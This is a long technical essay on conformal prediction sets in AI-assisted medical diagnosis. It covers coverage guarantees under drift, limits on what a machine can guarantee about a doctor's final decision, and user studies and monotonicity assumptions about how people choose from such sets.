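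The experiments are more encouraging. One experiment switched between clean and severely distorted photographs every 500 images and measured coverage over windows of 100 images. The new method and a simpler variant stayed closest to 90% coverage, and their advantage was most noticeable around sudden changes.

Comparing with one fixed cut-off is questionable if the doctor has changed, since no single value may have been right throughout. Liang and colleagues instead add up, over all cases, the gap between each case's probability of coverage and the target. Their algorithm keeps its cut-off until the number of misses in some recent stretch becomes implausible, then starts calibrating afresh. If the distribution of scores changes abruptly N times in T cases, the total gap is at most √((N + 1)T), up to constants and logarithms. Ignoring those factors, the bound on the average gap over 10,000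 cases is about 2 percentage points with four changes and 10 points with 99. No algorithm that sets its cut-off from past scores can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

This comes much closer to a statement about the next patient, but it requires independent cases. Independence allows the doctor to get worse in March and better in June, but it doesn't allow her to write longer lists because the machine dropped a diagnosis yesterday, since today's case would then depend on yesterday's. The better measure of performance therefore brings back an assumption about the person, which rules out the human-to-AI adaptation that made exchangeability doubtful.

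Subgroups are easier to protect. If the groups don't overlap, the hospital can keep a separate moving cut-off for each, and the telescoping proof applies to each group separately. The margin is 21 divided by the number of patients in the group, which is still more than 10 percentage points for a group of 200. For overlapping groups, such as women and people over 80, Gui and colleagues point to "multivalid" methods, which control coverage across groups under smoothness conditions on the scores. Jessica warns against dismissing all conformal methods just because the simplest ones guarantee only an overall average.

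Dropping exchangeability weakens guarantees on set size more. Srinivas studies numerical predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a rescaled length of stay, and compares an algorithm's intervals with the shortest fixed interval that would have reached the target coverage in hindsight. An algorithm can match that length with almost no loss of coverage when cases are exchangeable, but it has to make extra mistakes when they are arbitrary. If its intervals may be up to five times as long as the best one, and the shortest length of interest is a thousandth of the scale, the number of mistakes is about ln 1000/ln 5 ≈ 4.3 times the target, up to a constant.

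Outcomes may begin in a tiny range and then spread out in jumps. After each jump, an algorithm makes more mistakes before there is enough evidence for a longer interval. Srinivas's algorithm makes these mistakes because it keeps an interval until it has missed too many outcomes. It then takes the shortest interval that would have covered enough outcomes so far and stretches it.

Srinivas also proves that no algorithm can be optimal for both arbitrary and exchangeable data. This is compatible with Gui and colleagues' finding that adding a loose limit on the error count does not worsen performance when the data are well behaved. They don't count set size, so their method can meet the limit on an adversarial sequence by returning every possible answer.

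### From a count back to probabilities

An error count gives some information about probabilities even if the doctor changes from case to case. Let p(t) be the probability that the machine's set misses the truth for patient t, given everything that happened before that patient. This probability may depend on the doctor's mood, yesterday's errors or the position of the cut-off. Nobody can observe p(t), and the hospital sees only e(t), but the average of the p(t) still cannot be far above the observed error rate.

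1. Write D(t) = p(t) − e(t). Given the past, D(t) is zero on average, because p(t) is the average of e(t). A running sum of such terms is called a martingale.
2. Given the past, D(t) can take only two values, which are 1 apart. Hoeffding's lemma then states that the average of exp(λD(t)) is at most exp(λ²/8) for any positive number λ.
3. Multiply these bounds over T cases. The average of exp(λ(D(1) + … + D(T))) is at most exp(Tλ²/8).
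4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the sum of the D(t) reaches Tr is at most exp(Tλ²/8 − λTr). The choice λ = 4r makes this as small as possible, namely exp(−2Tr²).
5. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve for r, which gives r = √(ln 20/(2T)).

For 1,000 cases, r is 0.039, so with 95% confidence the average risk of these patients was at most 3.9 percentage points above the observed error rate, whatever the doctor did. The result is called the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality.

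If the machine missed 105 of 1,000 diagnoses, the average risk was at most 14.4%. The hospital can also bound the average risk before it sees any data by combining the inequality with the online bound. A moving cut-off with a 10% target allows at most 121 errors in 1,000 cases, so the average risk will be at most 16.0%. Over 10,000 cases, this upper bound is 11.4%.

The inequality is crude when errors are rare. With no errors in 300 cases, it limits the average risk to 7%, whereas the binomial test for a stable team gave 1%. A sharper martingale argument recovers the 1% limit. The chance that the risks of the 300 cases add up to 3 or more and no error occurs is at most e^(−3), or about 5%, so the average risk was below 1% with 95% confidence. The binomial test's conclusion therefore still holds when the doctor's behavior changes over time, but only for the average risk of those 300 patients.

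Without exchangeability, a bound on the average risk doesn't give a probability of error for the next case. If the average risk over 1,000 patients is 16%, at most 320 of them faced a risk of 50% or more, but the next patient could also face a risk that high. The number of cases must also be fixed in advance. A hospital that checks its error rate every week and stops when the rate looks good needs a wider bound that holds at all times simultaneously.

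### If the doctor changes only a little

Between stable and arbitrary behaviour, there is a guarantee for the next patient that weakens with the amount of change. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the hospital give each old case i a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and use a weighted percentile of the old scores as the cut-off. They prove that

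coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w(1)d(1) + … + w(n)d(n))/(1 + w(1) + … + w(n)).

Here d(i) measures how much the distribution of the scores changes when old case i and the new case trade places. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, meaning the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If the cases are exchangeable, every d(i) is zero and the usual guarantee holds, whatever the weights.

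Suppose a hospital has 1,000 independent cases, and the distribution of scores shifts by 0.0001 from each case to the next. The distribution for a case k patients ago is then at most 0.0001k away from that for the new case. Barber and colleagues show that swapping the two cases changes the joint distribution of the scores by at most twice this distance. With equal weights, the hospital loses at most 10 percentage points of coverage, so it is still guaranteed 80%. If it multiplies the weight by 0.99 for each case further back, it loses at most 2 points.

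The weights have their own drawback, because old cases now contribute little. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes this effect with an effective sample size, which here is about 199 instead of 1,000. Coverage therefore varies more from one set of calibration cases to another. If the doctor drifts ten times as fast, the loss in coverage can reach 20 points even with these weights.

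Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on the Australian electricity data. Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% coverage target over a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed near it.

The hospital doesn't know the distances d(i). *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) notes that, for weights chosen from the data, nobody can compute the corresponding distances from a single stream of cases. Barber and colleagues, whose weights are fixed, acknowledge that anyone who uses their method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum of distances is small.

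The hospital can at least look for signs that exchangeability has failed. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a test that works like a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake after each case by a factor that depends on the new score's rank among the old ones. If the cases are exchangeable, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence of change. A low stake doesn't prove that the doctor is stable, because the test may be poorly suited to detecting the kind of change that occurred.

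### Is robustness possible without knowledge?

Jessica's post raises an objection that seems to contradict the online theorems. She writes that some medical papers suggest conformal methods can give valid coverage under a shift in the data without further assumptions. She replies that there is no "knowledge-free" way around violations of the usual assumptions. Even the least demanding approach she knows requires the user to choose in advance a class of shifts to guard against.

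She is right about the next patient, and the example with 500 diseases shows why. Without any restriction on what may come next, a prediction set must include about 90% of the catalogue to have a 90% probability of coverage. Barber and colleagues' bound avoids this only if the hospital knows something about the amount of drift.

The online theorems require no such knowledge, but they concern the share of errors among patients whose diagnoses the hospital has since confirmed. They use these confirmed diagnoses in place of an assumption about the shift, and each diagnosis is confirmed too late to improve the set shown for that patient. A hospital would be wrong to tell a patient that the set on the screen has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis "whatever the doctor does", because the probability and the freedom from assumptions come from different theorems.

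How much this matters in practice depends on how far real data drift. A commenter on the post, who predicts individual health insurance costs, expected Covid to ruin the coverage of the prediction intervals but reports that it did not. This anecdote comes without figures and concerns claims data, where no doctor reacts to a machine. The commenter also found the usual measures of drift too noisy to be useful and wondered about monitoring for falling coverage instead. Liang and colleagues' restart rule does essentially that, but it also needs a confirmed diagnosis for every case.

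## Does the guarantee reach the person's final decision?

Including the true diagnosis in the machine's set of possible diagnoses helps the patient only if the doctor then chooses it. The guarantees so far cover only the set. A guarantee about the doctor's final diagnosis would also have to cover what she does after seeing the set.

### Why no machine output can limit her errors

Suppose the hospital wants a machine that keeps the doctor's final diagnoses wrong less than 5% of the time, however she behaves. She might ignore the screen and write "common cold" for every patient. If no patient has a cold, she is always wrong, whatever the machine displays. So no method of choosing the machine's output can guarantee an error rate below 100%. This doctor isn't malicious and her behavior never changes, so the argument also holds when cases are exchangeable.

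If the hospital requires her to choose from the set, she can be right only when the set contains the true diagnosis, so coverage is an upper limit on her accuracy. The lower limit is the share of patients whose set contains only the true diagnosis, because those are the only cases where she can't choose wrongly. If 90 of 100 sets contain the true diagnosis, and 38 of those contain no other, her accuracy can be anywhere from 38% to 90%. The hospital can raise the lower limit only by issuing more correct sets with a single diagnosis, and for those patients the machine makes the decision.

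For final diagnoses, the machine also lacks the safe setting that the online proofs need. If it returns the whole catalogue, the doctor can still choose the wrong diagnosis, and switching it off doesn't prevent the errors she makes alone. If she is used to seeing warnings, she may even take a blank screen as reassurance.

A more modest aim would be to avoid decision-level counterfactual harm, where she would have been right without the machine but is wrong with it. The limit on harm in the machine's set doesn't ensure this either. She may correctly list pulmonary embolism, see it in the machine's set beside a disease she hadn't considered, and switch to that disease. The algorithm counts no error because the machine's set still contains the correct diagnosis. Complementarity makes such switches more likely, since a machine that adds diseases to recover correct diagnoses she missed also adds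 many wrong ones.

### How should she use a set?

Most doctors do look at the screen, so it matters how a sensible person should use a prediction set. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the ideal use of sets with that of calibrated probabilities and conclude that the best way to use a set is underdefined.

Suppose a doctor is given a prediction set containing pneumonia, bronchitis and embolism. Their probabilities might be 88%, 1% and 1%, or 30% each. She should probably treat the pneumonia in the first case and order another test in the second, but the set is the same in both. She can't use the 90% coverage rate to tell the cases apart either, because it is only an average over patients.

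The most likely diagnosis may be the wrong one to act on. A commenter on a post by Jessica Hullman on the Columbia statistics blog describes a patient who is more likely to have heartburn than a heart attack but should still go to hospital. A prediction set that contains both diagnoses doesn't show whether the chance of a heart attack is 2% or 40%.

Sets may still have an advantage over the usual display of one answer with a confidence value. Hullman and colleagues suggest that sets may better convey that several answers fit the available information. They add that researchers still don't clearly understand how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

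### Two calibrated opinions can combine into a worse one

Calibrated probabilities would give the doctor more information, but they wouldn't produce a guarantee. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) considers yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has a particular disease, for which a person and a model each give a calibrated probability. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into an answer. For example, the hospital could average them and answer "yes" if the average is above 50%, or follow either the person or the model, whichever is more confident.

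They call a strategy reliable if, in every possible population of patients, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two parties. This is a low bar, since it doesn't ask for any improvement. Their theorem states that every reliable strategy always follows the same party, except possibly when the other party is completely certain. (It may also break ties at exactly 50% in a fixed way, which doesn't affect accuracy.)

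Their proof contains a recipe for building counterexamples. Applied to averaging, it produces these 24 patients:

| Patients | Doctor's probability | Model's probability | Average | Ill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 45% | yes |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 30% | no |
| 7 | 0% | 30% | 15% | no |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 45% | yes |
| 7 | 30% | 0% | 15% | no |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 30% | no |

The doctor is calibrated. Three of the five patients she gives a 60% chance of being ill are ill, as are three of the ten she gives 30% and none of the nine she gives 0%. The same is true of the model. Each of them alone gives the right answer for 19 of the 24 patients. The average of their two probabilities never reaches 50%, so averaging gives the answer "no" for everyone and is right for only 18.

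The recipe starts from a pair of probabilities at which the strategy contradicts the doctor. If the doctor's probability is 60% and the model's is 30%, she would answer "yes" but averaging gives "no", so the recipe makes all patients with this pair ill. It then adds healthy patients in the numbers needed to keep both the doctor and the model calibrated. The lower half of the table applies the same recipe to a pair at which the strategy contradicts the model. The recipe works against any strategy that doesn't always follow the same party, apart from the exceptions in the theorem.

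The strategy lacks information about how the two opinions are related. In this table, a patient is ill exactly when neither party answers 0%. A hospital that had recorded both probabilities and the outcomes would notice this and get all 24 right. Without such records, it could still follow the doctor except when the model is certain, which gives 21 right answers. Peng and colleagues suggest this arrangement, where one party decides and the other only overrides obvious mistakes. A 95% probability isn't enough for an override, because it may be badly wrong among the patients on whom the two parties disagree.

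A doctor who always combines the model's probability with her own in the same way is also following a collaboration strategy. Even if she has no biases and both probabilities are calibrated, there may be patient populations on which she is less accurate than either she or the model would be alone. The theorem doesn't show how common such populations are, and it covers only accuracy on yes/no questions. If the hospital instead measures the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, averaging the two probabilities is reliable.

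Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make collaboration succeed in other settings. The first is that opinions are independent, as juries and some machine learning methods require, but nobody can ensure this for a doctor and a model who assess the same patient. The second is that a method can learn from past cases when to trust which party. The calibration cases serve this purpose for the two cut-offs on a doctor's list, although the resulting guarantee applies to a set that may contain several answers.

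### What a coin toss can identify

The hospital can measure the machine's effect on her decisions even if it can't bound her errors in advance. Suppose it tosses a fair coin for each patient and shows her the machine's set only if the coin lands heads. Let e₁ be 1 if she would misdiagnose the patient after seeing the set and 0 if not, and define e₀ the same way for when she doesn't see it. The hospital can never observe both for the same patient, but it can estimate the average of e₁ − e₀, which is the set's effect on her error rate.

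1. Score the patient +1 if she is wrong with the set or right without it, and −1 otherwise.
2. With heads, the score is 2e₁ − 1. With tails, it is 1 − 2e₀.
3. Each happens half the time, so the expected score is ((2e₁ − 1) + (1 − 2e₀))/2 = e₁ − e₀.
4. The scores' distances from their expected values form a martingale, because the next toss is fair whatever has happened before. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then puts the average score over T patients within √(2 ln 40/T) of the true average effect, with 95% confidence.

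None of these steps depends on how the doctor thinks, which may change after every patient. The hospital only has to toss the coin honestly, show the set according to the result, and learn every patient's true diagnosis.

The margin is 8.6 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 2.7 points after 10,000. Suppose she misdiagnoses 60 of 500 patients with the set and 85 of 500 without it. The estimated effect of the set is to reduce her error rate by five points, but with a margin of 8.6 points, the true effect could still be a small increase.

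The result applies to a doctor who works with the machine about half the time. If this has dulled her own skills, she may do worse both with the machine and without it, and comparing the two groups of patients won't reveal the decline. To detect it, the hospital would have to assign each doctor or department to work either with or without the machine for months.

An average effect can also hide harm. If she is right for 80% of patients without the set and 85% with it, decision-level counterfactual harm could affect between 0% and 15% of patients. At the upper end, for every 100 patients, the set would make 15 diagnoses wrong that would have been right without it, and 20 right that would have been wrong. Randomizing by coin flip can't distinguish these possibilities, because it reveals only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

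The coin flip also justifies comparisons only between the groups it created. If the hospital compares patients for whom the machine made an error with the rest, the two groups may differ in many other ways.

### A simulated doctor who is told to listen

In their 2026 paper on conversations, Noorani and colleagues use two experiments to test whether limits on the machine's errors change final decisions. Both experiments use the current-list rule for harm.

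The first experiment used synthetic patients from DDXPlus, with one language model, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the doctor and another, DeepSeek-Chat, as the machine. The doctor received the patient's demographic details and initial symptoms, and the machine received other clinical findings. The doctor had to list exactly two diagnoses in each round. A conversation could last up to six rounds, after which the doctor gave a final list.

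The machine's error rates settled near their targets. The simulated doctor more often abandoned a correct first guess when Noorani and colleagues allowed more harm errors, and more often ended up with a correct answer it had first missed when they required more recoveries.

The instructions to the simulated doctor make this result less surprising. They state that the machine's unexpected suggestions probably rest on clinical evidence, and they tell the doctor not to stubbornly repeat its previous answer. The doctor may stop only once its likely diagnosis appears in the machine's set. A doctor with these instructions will tend to follow the machine, so the simulation can't show whether real people would.

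### Fifty people counting shapes

For the second experiment, Noorani and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each completed 20 trials, for 1,000 conversations in total. In each trial, the participant saw a cluttered image for one second and estimated the number of triangles, squares or stars, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. The machine, a Gemini model that received a heavily degraded copy of the image, replied with its own set. The participant then saw the image for another half second and revised the range, the machine updated its set, and the participant gave a final range.

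Each participant used one of three versions of the algorithm. Algorithm A had a target of 5% for harm errors and 50% for complementarity errors. Algorithm B raised the harm target to 30%, and Algorithm C raised the complementarity target to 70%. Participants worked one at a time, and everyone assigned to the same version shared its moving cut-offs. The error rates again settled near their targets, although the participants differed.

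With Algorithm A, people whose first range contained the right number abandoned that number in 5.1% of trials without a harm error and in 35.3% of trials with one. With Algorithm B, people whose first range missed the right number recovered it in 35.8% of trials when the machine's set contained it and in 6.4% when the set did not. Noorani and colleagues conclude that machine errors can directly cause people to discard correct answers.

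If these gaps were entirely causal, preventing ten harm errors would save about three correct answers, and ten more recoveries by the machine would lead to about three more recoveries by people. Even when the machine offered the right number, nearly two thirds of the participants who had missed it still left it out of their final range.

Image difficulty could also explain part of both gaps. The machine is more likely to drop the right number when the image is crowded, and a participant who guessed the count in a crowded image correctly may have been lucky and may change the guess after a second look. Suppose people abandon 4% of correct answers on easy images and 36% on hard ones, whatever the machine shows them. If nearly all harm errors occur on hard images, the data will show a gap like the one reported even though the machine has no influence. The researchers degraded only the machine's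 copy of each image, which weakens this explanation without ruling it out, because some of the machine's errors must have causes that don't make counting hard for people.

The 35.3% also seems to rest on very few trials. About a third of the 1,000 conversations used Algorithm A, and a 5% harm rate would produce about 17 harm errors among them. Six out of 17 is 35.3%. If the figure comes from those counts, its 95% interval runs from 14% to 62%. That interval doesn't account for the possibility that some of these trials may come from the same person.

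Comparing the three versions gives better evidence that the targets matter, because the assignment didn't depend on the images, which avoids the problem of difficulty. Participants abandoned correct answers more often with Algorithm B than with A, and recovered fewer missed ones with C than with A. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if the machine's errors influence people.

This isn't strong evidence, however. Each version had only about 17 participants, and Noorani and colleagues show the differences in bar charts without discussing their statistical uncertainty. They describe the assignment as random, but participants were assigned to the versions in turn. This is probably harmless because participants didn't know which version they had. The shared cut-offs are more of a problem, since one participant's trials affected the sets that later participants saw, so the participants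 aren't independent observations.

All three groups had a machine, so the experiment can compare stricter targets with looser ones, but it can't show whether people would have done better without a machine. Their first ranges aren't a fair substitute for a control group, because people saw the image again before giving their final answer.

### Sets that vary in length

Researchers have also run larger trials in which people see one prediction set and then decide. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people for three tasks. Participants identified an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, they randomly assigned 50 people to work without help, 50 to see the model's three most likely answers, and 50 to see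 a conformal set. Both kinds of set had the same coverage, and neither included probabilities for individual answers.

The table shows effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference in mean accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Coverage of conformal sets | Average size | Conformal sets vs no help | Conformal sets vs three answers |
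|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences are statistically significant in t-tests, which assume that a group's average accuracy is roughly normally distributed. The trial relies on this approximation, although it makes no assumptions about how people decide. A distribution-free bound of the Hoeffding type would have a margin of about 27 percentage points with 50 people per group, and reducing the margin to five points would take almost 1,500 people per group.

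Conformal sets had the same coverage as fixed sets of three answers, so coverage can't explain their advantage. They are shorter on average, and their length shows how uncertain the model is. They helped most when they contained a single answer. In the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues also tried longer sets with the same coverage target, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. Accuracy was 56.9% with the longer sets and 59.1% with the shorter ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

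In the emotion task, the sets contained the right answer 91.8% of the time, but participants chose it only 59.1% of the time. So in at least 32.7% of trials, the set contained the right answer and the participant did not choose it. This may be partly because emotions in short comments are ambiguous, so people may reasonably disagree with the official label.

In the three tasks, participants picked an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, which is close to the set's stated coverage. They may have taken the guarantee at face value, which would be a problem if the guarantee were wrong.

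The averages also hid some harm. For a few objects that the model recognised poorly, such as buckets and batteries, people with conformal sets did worse than people without help. Cresswell and colleagues noticed this after the fact and didn't test it for significance.

### A thousand possible labels

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results on a harder task. They randomly assigned 600 people to four displays and asked each person to label 16 images from 1,000 possible labels. One display showed no predictions. The others showed the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Unlike in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the top answers came with the model's probabilities. Twelve of the 16 images had severe distortions, such as blur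 or frost, that were absent from the calibration data.

Across all images, people were right 41% of the time without predictions, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. All three displays therefore made people much more accurate, but the differences among them were small on average.

The display mattered more for some kinds of images. On distorted images that were still easy for the model, people did best with the single top answer (89.6%) and worst with conformal sets (79.5%), even though every display contained the right label. On hard images without distortion, accuracy with conformal sets was 74.2% when the sets had about eight labels, but 52.8% when they had about 50.

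The table shows accuracy on distorted images that were hard for the model. Conformal sets contained the right label for 90% of these images.

| Average size of conformal set | No predictions | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The set nearly doubled people's accuracy when it had 30 labels but didn't help at all when it had 91, even though coverage was the same. The top ten answers contained the right label for only 20% of the images in the lower row, and people who saw them did 22 points worse than people who saw no predictions. Because the displays were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a display can make people's decisions worse. Each row covers only ten images, though, so the figures might differ with another ten.

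The distortions broke the exchangeability that the 95% guarantee relies on, but coverage stayed high. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the study, writes in her post about it that the researchers would ideally have tested sets whose stated coverage was false. She also argues that an expression of uncertainty with a bad guarantee can still be useful if it makes people consider more possibilities. An accurate coverage guarantee is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for usefulness, which is a reason to measure decisions directly.

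The participants in both trials were members of the public, and doctors might use prediction sets differently. *From Tool to Teammate* found that clinicians scored higher with an AI system, but that system gave opinions rather than sets.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Each of these trials mainly tests whether people do better with a machine than without one. Team complementarity also requires the team to beat the machine alone. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people with conformal sets met this standard only on the photographs. In the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people who saw its conformal sets. The model alone also did better in the task with names.

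This pattern seems to be common. Peng and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, as evidence that most studies of human-AI collaboration do not find team complementarity. Noorani and colleagues also cite it, adding that the combinations typically did better than people alone. The meta-analysis covers many kinds of assistance, so it isn't specific to prediction sets.

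One explanation is that people override good advice as well as bad. If a doctor changes the model's answer for 20% of patients, the team is more accurate than the model alone only if she is right more often than the model on those patients. The swap test of Alur and colleagues showed that doctors can know something that an algorithm's inputs lack, but a doctor also has to recognise the patients for whom that knowledge should override the model's answer.

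A hospital that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis can't use the machine alone, so the relevant comparison is between a doctor with the system and a doctor without it. The trials are fairly encouraging here, but they measured average effects on the people and tasks studied, and none of them provides a limit on the errors of the next doctor to use the system.

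## Which assumptions about people buy a stronger promise?

No machine output can limit the errors of a doctor who may ignore it, so a guarantee about her decisions must assume something about her. The assumption can be much weaker than a full account of her reasoning. Researchers have assumed, for example, only that shorter lists don't confuse people, or that a person answers truthfully when a robot asks for help. A hospital needs to know what each assumption adds to the guarantee, whether data could show it to be false, and what kind of doctor would violate it.

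### A formula for her choice

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes one of the strongest assumptions. The doctor must choose from the machine's set, and the paper assumes that she does so according to a multinomial logit model, a standard formula in research on choice. Under this model, removing some options doesn't change the ratios between her chances of choosing the others.

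Suppose that, working alone, she diagnoses patients who have an embolism correctly 50% of the time, and otherwise says pneumonia 30% of the time, bronchitis 10% and something else 10%. If the set contains only embolism and pneumonia, the formula predicts that she will choose embolism for 50/80 = 62.5% of these patients. Adding bronchitis to the set lowers the prediction to 50/90 = 55.6%. The hospital can make these predictions from a table of her unaided diagnoses, before she sees any sets.

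A longer set contains the correct answer more often but also gives her more wrong answers to choose from. With 1,200 calibration cases, there are only 1,200 different cut-offs. The hospital uses another 1,200 cases to predict her accuracy at each cut-off and picks the one with the highest prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, all 1,200 predictions are within about 6.5 percentage points of her true accuracy with 95% confidence, so the chosen cut-off is at most 13 points worse than the best one. The researchers call this margin conservative, and in their simulations the chosen cut-off performed almost as well as the best.

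The margin allows for random variation in which cases the hospital sampled, but not for errors in the table of unaided diagnoses or for a doctor who doesn't follow the formula. For example, a doctor might first decide between embolism and pneumonia, and only then between bacterial and viral pneumonia. Working alone, she might diagnose half of her embolism patients correctly and split the rest equally between the two kinds of pneumonia. If the machine removes viral pneumonia, the formula predicts that she will be right for 67% of her embolism patients. She will still be right for 50%, because she moves all her viral diagnoses to bacterial pneumonia.

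A hospital can look for this behaviour by showing her different sets for similar patients and comparing the ratios. Psychologists and marketing researchers have reported such departures from the formula since the 1970s.

Straitouri and colleagues tested how much it would matter if people departed from the formula. They simulated experts who benefited less and less from a set, until they benefited only when it contained only the right answer. On a collection of small photographs, these experts still gained, because accurate classifiers often return just the right answer. When the formula held, it predicted 99.0% accuracy with the best of three classifiers, compared with 94.7% for people alone and 96.4% for that classifier alone. No real person used the system, so the 99.0% also depends on the formula.

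### Fewer options, no more mistakes

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, drop the formula and assume only that extra wrong options don't help. Let C be a set that contains the true diagnosis, and let C′ be a longer set that contains everything in C. Interventional monotonicity requires that, for patients with the same record x,

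P(right when shown C | x) ≥ P(right when shown C′ | x).

This is a statement about averages over doctors and patients. Counterfactual monotonicity is stricter because it requires that any doctor who would be right about a particular patient with C′ would also be right with C, everything else being equal.

The stricter assumption makes it much faster to find the best cut-off by trial and error. Suppose the hospital is comparing 120 cut-offs and shows the doctor the set that the middle one produces.

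- If she picks the true diagnosis, she would also have been right with every shorter set that contains it. With sets that lack it, she would have been wrong, since she must choose from the set.
- If she is wrong although the set contains the truth, she would also have been wrong with every longer set.
- If the set lacks the truth, so does every shorter set, and she would have been wrong with all of them.

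Each patient therefore gives a result for at least about half of the remaining cut-offs, so the hospital needs about seven patients instead of 120 to get one result for each of the 120 cut-offs. The hospital repeats this and discards cut-offs that are clearly worse than others.

Regret here is the number of correct diagnoses lost. For m cut-offs, t patients so far and a planned total of T, the standard bound on regret grows like √(m t log T). Assuming counterfactual monotonicity reduces the bound to √(t log m log T). With 120 cut-offs, the new bound is about five times smaller, ignoring constants.

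The method works without a model of the expert. The theorem assumes that cases and answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the way people answer can't change over time. It also assumes that the hospital eventually learns every true diagnosis.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online and collected 194,407 answers about the 1,200 photographs in ImageNet-16H, all at the same level of distortion. They showed the photographs with every set that any cut-off could produce. When the set contained the right answer, people were more accurate with shorter sets, except on easy photographs, where they were nearly always right. This is good evidence for interventional monotonicity on average. But the researchers had too few answers to test it on single photographs, so they grouped photographs of similar difficulty and could have missed a few on which longer sets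 help.

The study also compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the set, with a lenient version that let them give another answer. The strict version produced higher accuracy at every competitive cut-off. In the lenient version, people chose the right answer when it was outside the set less often than they failed to choose it when it was in the set. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because people using the strict version also missed right answers that were in the set.

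A hospital may still hesitate to stop a doctor from recording a diagnosis she is sure of. The researchers point out that aircraft already have systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions. But the participants in their study were members of the public sorting pictures, and a doctor may have better reasons than they did to choose an answer outside the set.

### Why one doctor can't take the test twice

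To check counterfactual monotonicity for one doctor and one patient, the hospital would need the doctor's answers with both the short set and the long one. But she will already have seen the case when she gives her second answer, so the two answers can't be given under the same conditions. Another doctor can't stand in for her because he might reason differently.

Comparing groups doesn't solve the problem, because an average can hide harm here too. If 40% of doctors are right with a long set and 60% of similar doctors are right with a short one, the short set may have helped 20% and misled nobody, or helped 60% and misled the other 40%. Only the first satisfies counterfactual monotonicity.

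A larger set can help a doctor by reminding her of something to check. If the set contained only embolism and heart attack, she might wrongly choose heart attack. If it also contained a blood clot in the leg, she might examine the patient's calf, find it swollen and correctly choose embolism.

To test what happens when the assumption fails, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shuffled people's right and wrong answers among the sets that contained the truth. Even when they did this for every photograph, one version of their method found a cut-off with accuracy only 3.8% below the best. Shuffling makes the length of a set irrelevant but doesn't make longer sets systematically better, so the test is less reassuring about doctors who use the set as a reminder.

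### From monotonicity to a limit on harm

Randomly showing or hiding the prediction set isn't enough to measure how often the machine causes decision-level counterfactual harm, which means turning a diagnosis that would have been right into a wrong one. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows that this frequency can be estimated if we assume monotonicity.

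Working alone is the same as choosing from the whole catalogue, which is the longest possible set. Under counterfactual monotonicity, a doctor who is right with the catalogue is also right with any shorter set that contains the truth. She can be harmed only if the set lacks it, and then harm is certain because she must choose from the set. So

harm rate = P(she is right alone and the set lacks the truth).

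The hospital can estimate this from old cases in which she worked alone, without exposing a patient to the system. If her own list contains a single diagnosis, the event is the same as set-level harm, but the rate is a share of all patients instead of only those she diagnosed correctly.

To limit harm to 5% using 199 old cases, the hospital picks the strictest cut-off at which the sets would have dropped at most nine of the diagnoses she got right. Counting the new patient as a possible tenth gives 10/200 = 5%. This is an instance of conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other average losses.

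If only interventional monotonicity holds, the hospital can no longer calculate the harm rate, but it can still find limits for it.

1. When the set lacks the truth, she is harmed exactly when she would have been right alone. This gives the lower limit.
2. When the set contains the truth, harm can't be more frequent than her errors with the set.
3. By interventional monotonicity, she makes no more of these errors with the set than she would alone.

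The upper limit on the harm rate is therefore the lower limit plus the share of all patients whom the doctor gets wrong alone and whose sets contain the truth. Suppose a doctor working alone is right for 76 of 100 patients, and the sets lack the truth for two of those 76 and contain it for 19 of the other 24. The harm rate is then 2% under counterfactual monotonicity, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 21% under the interventional form.

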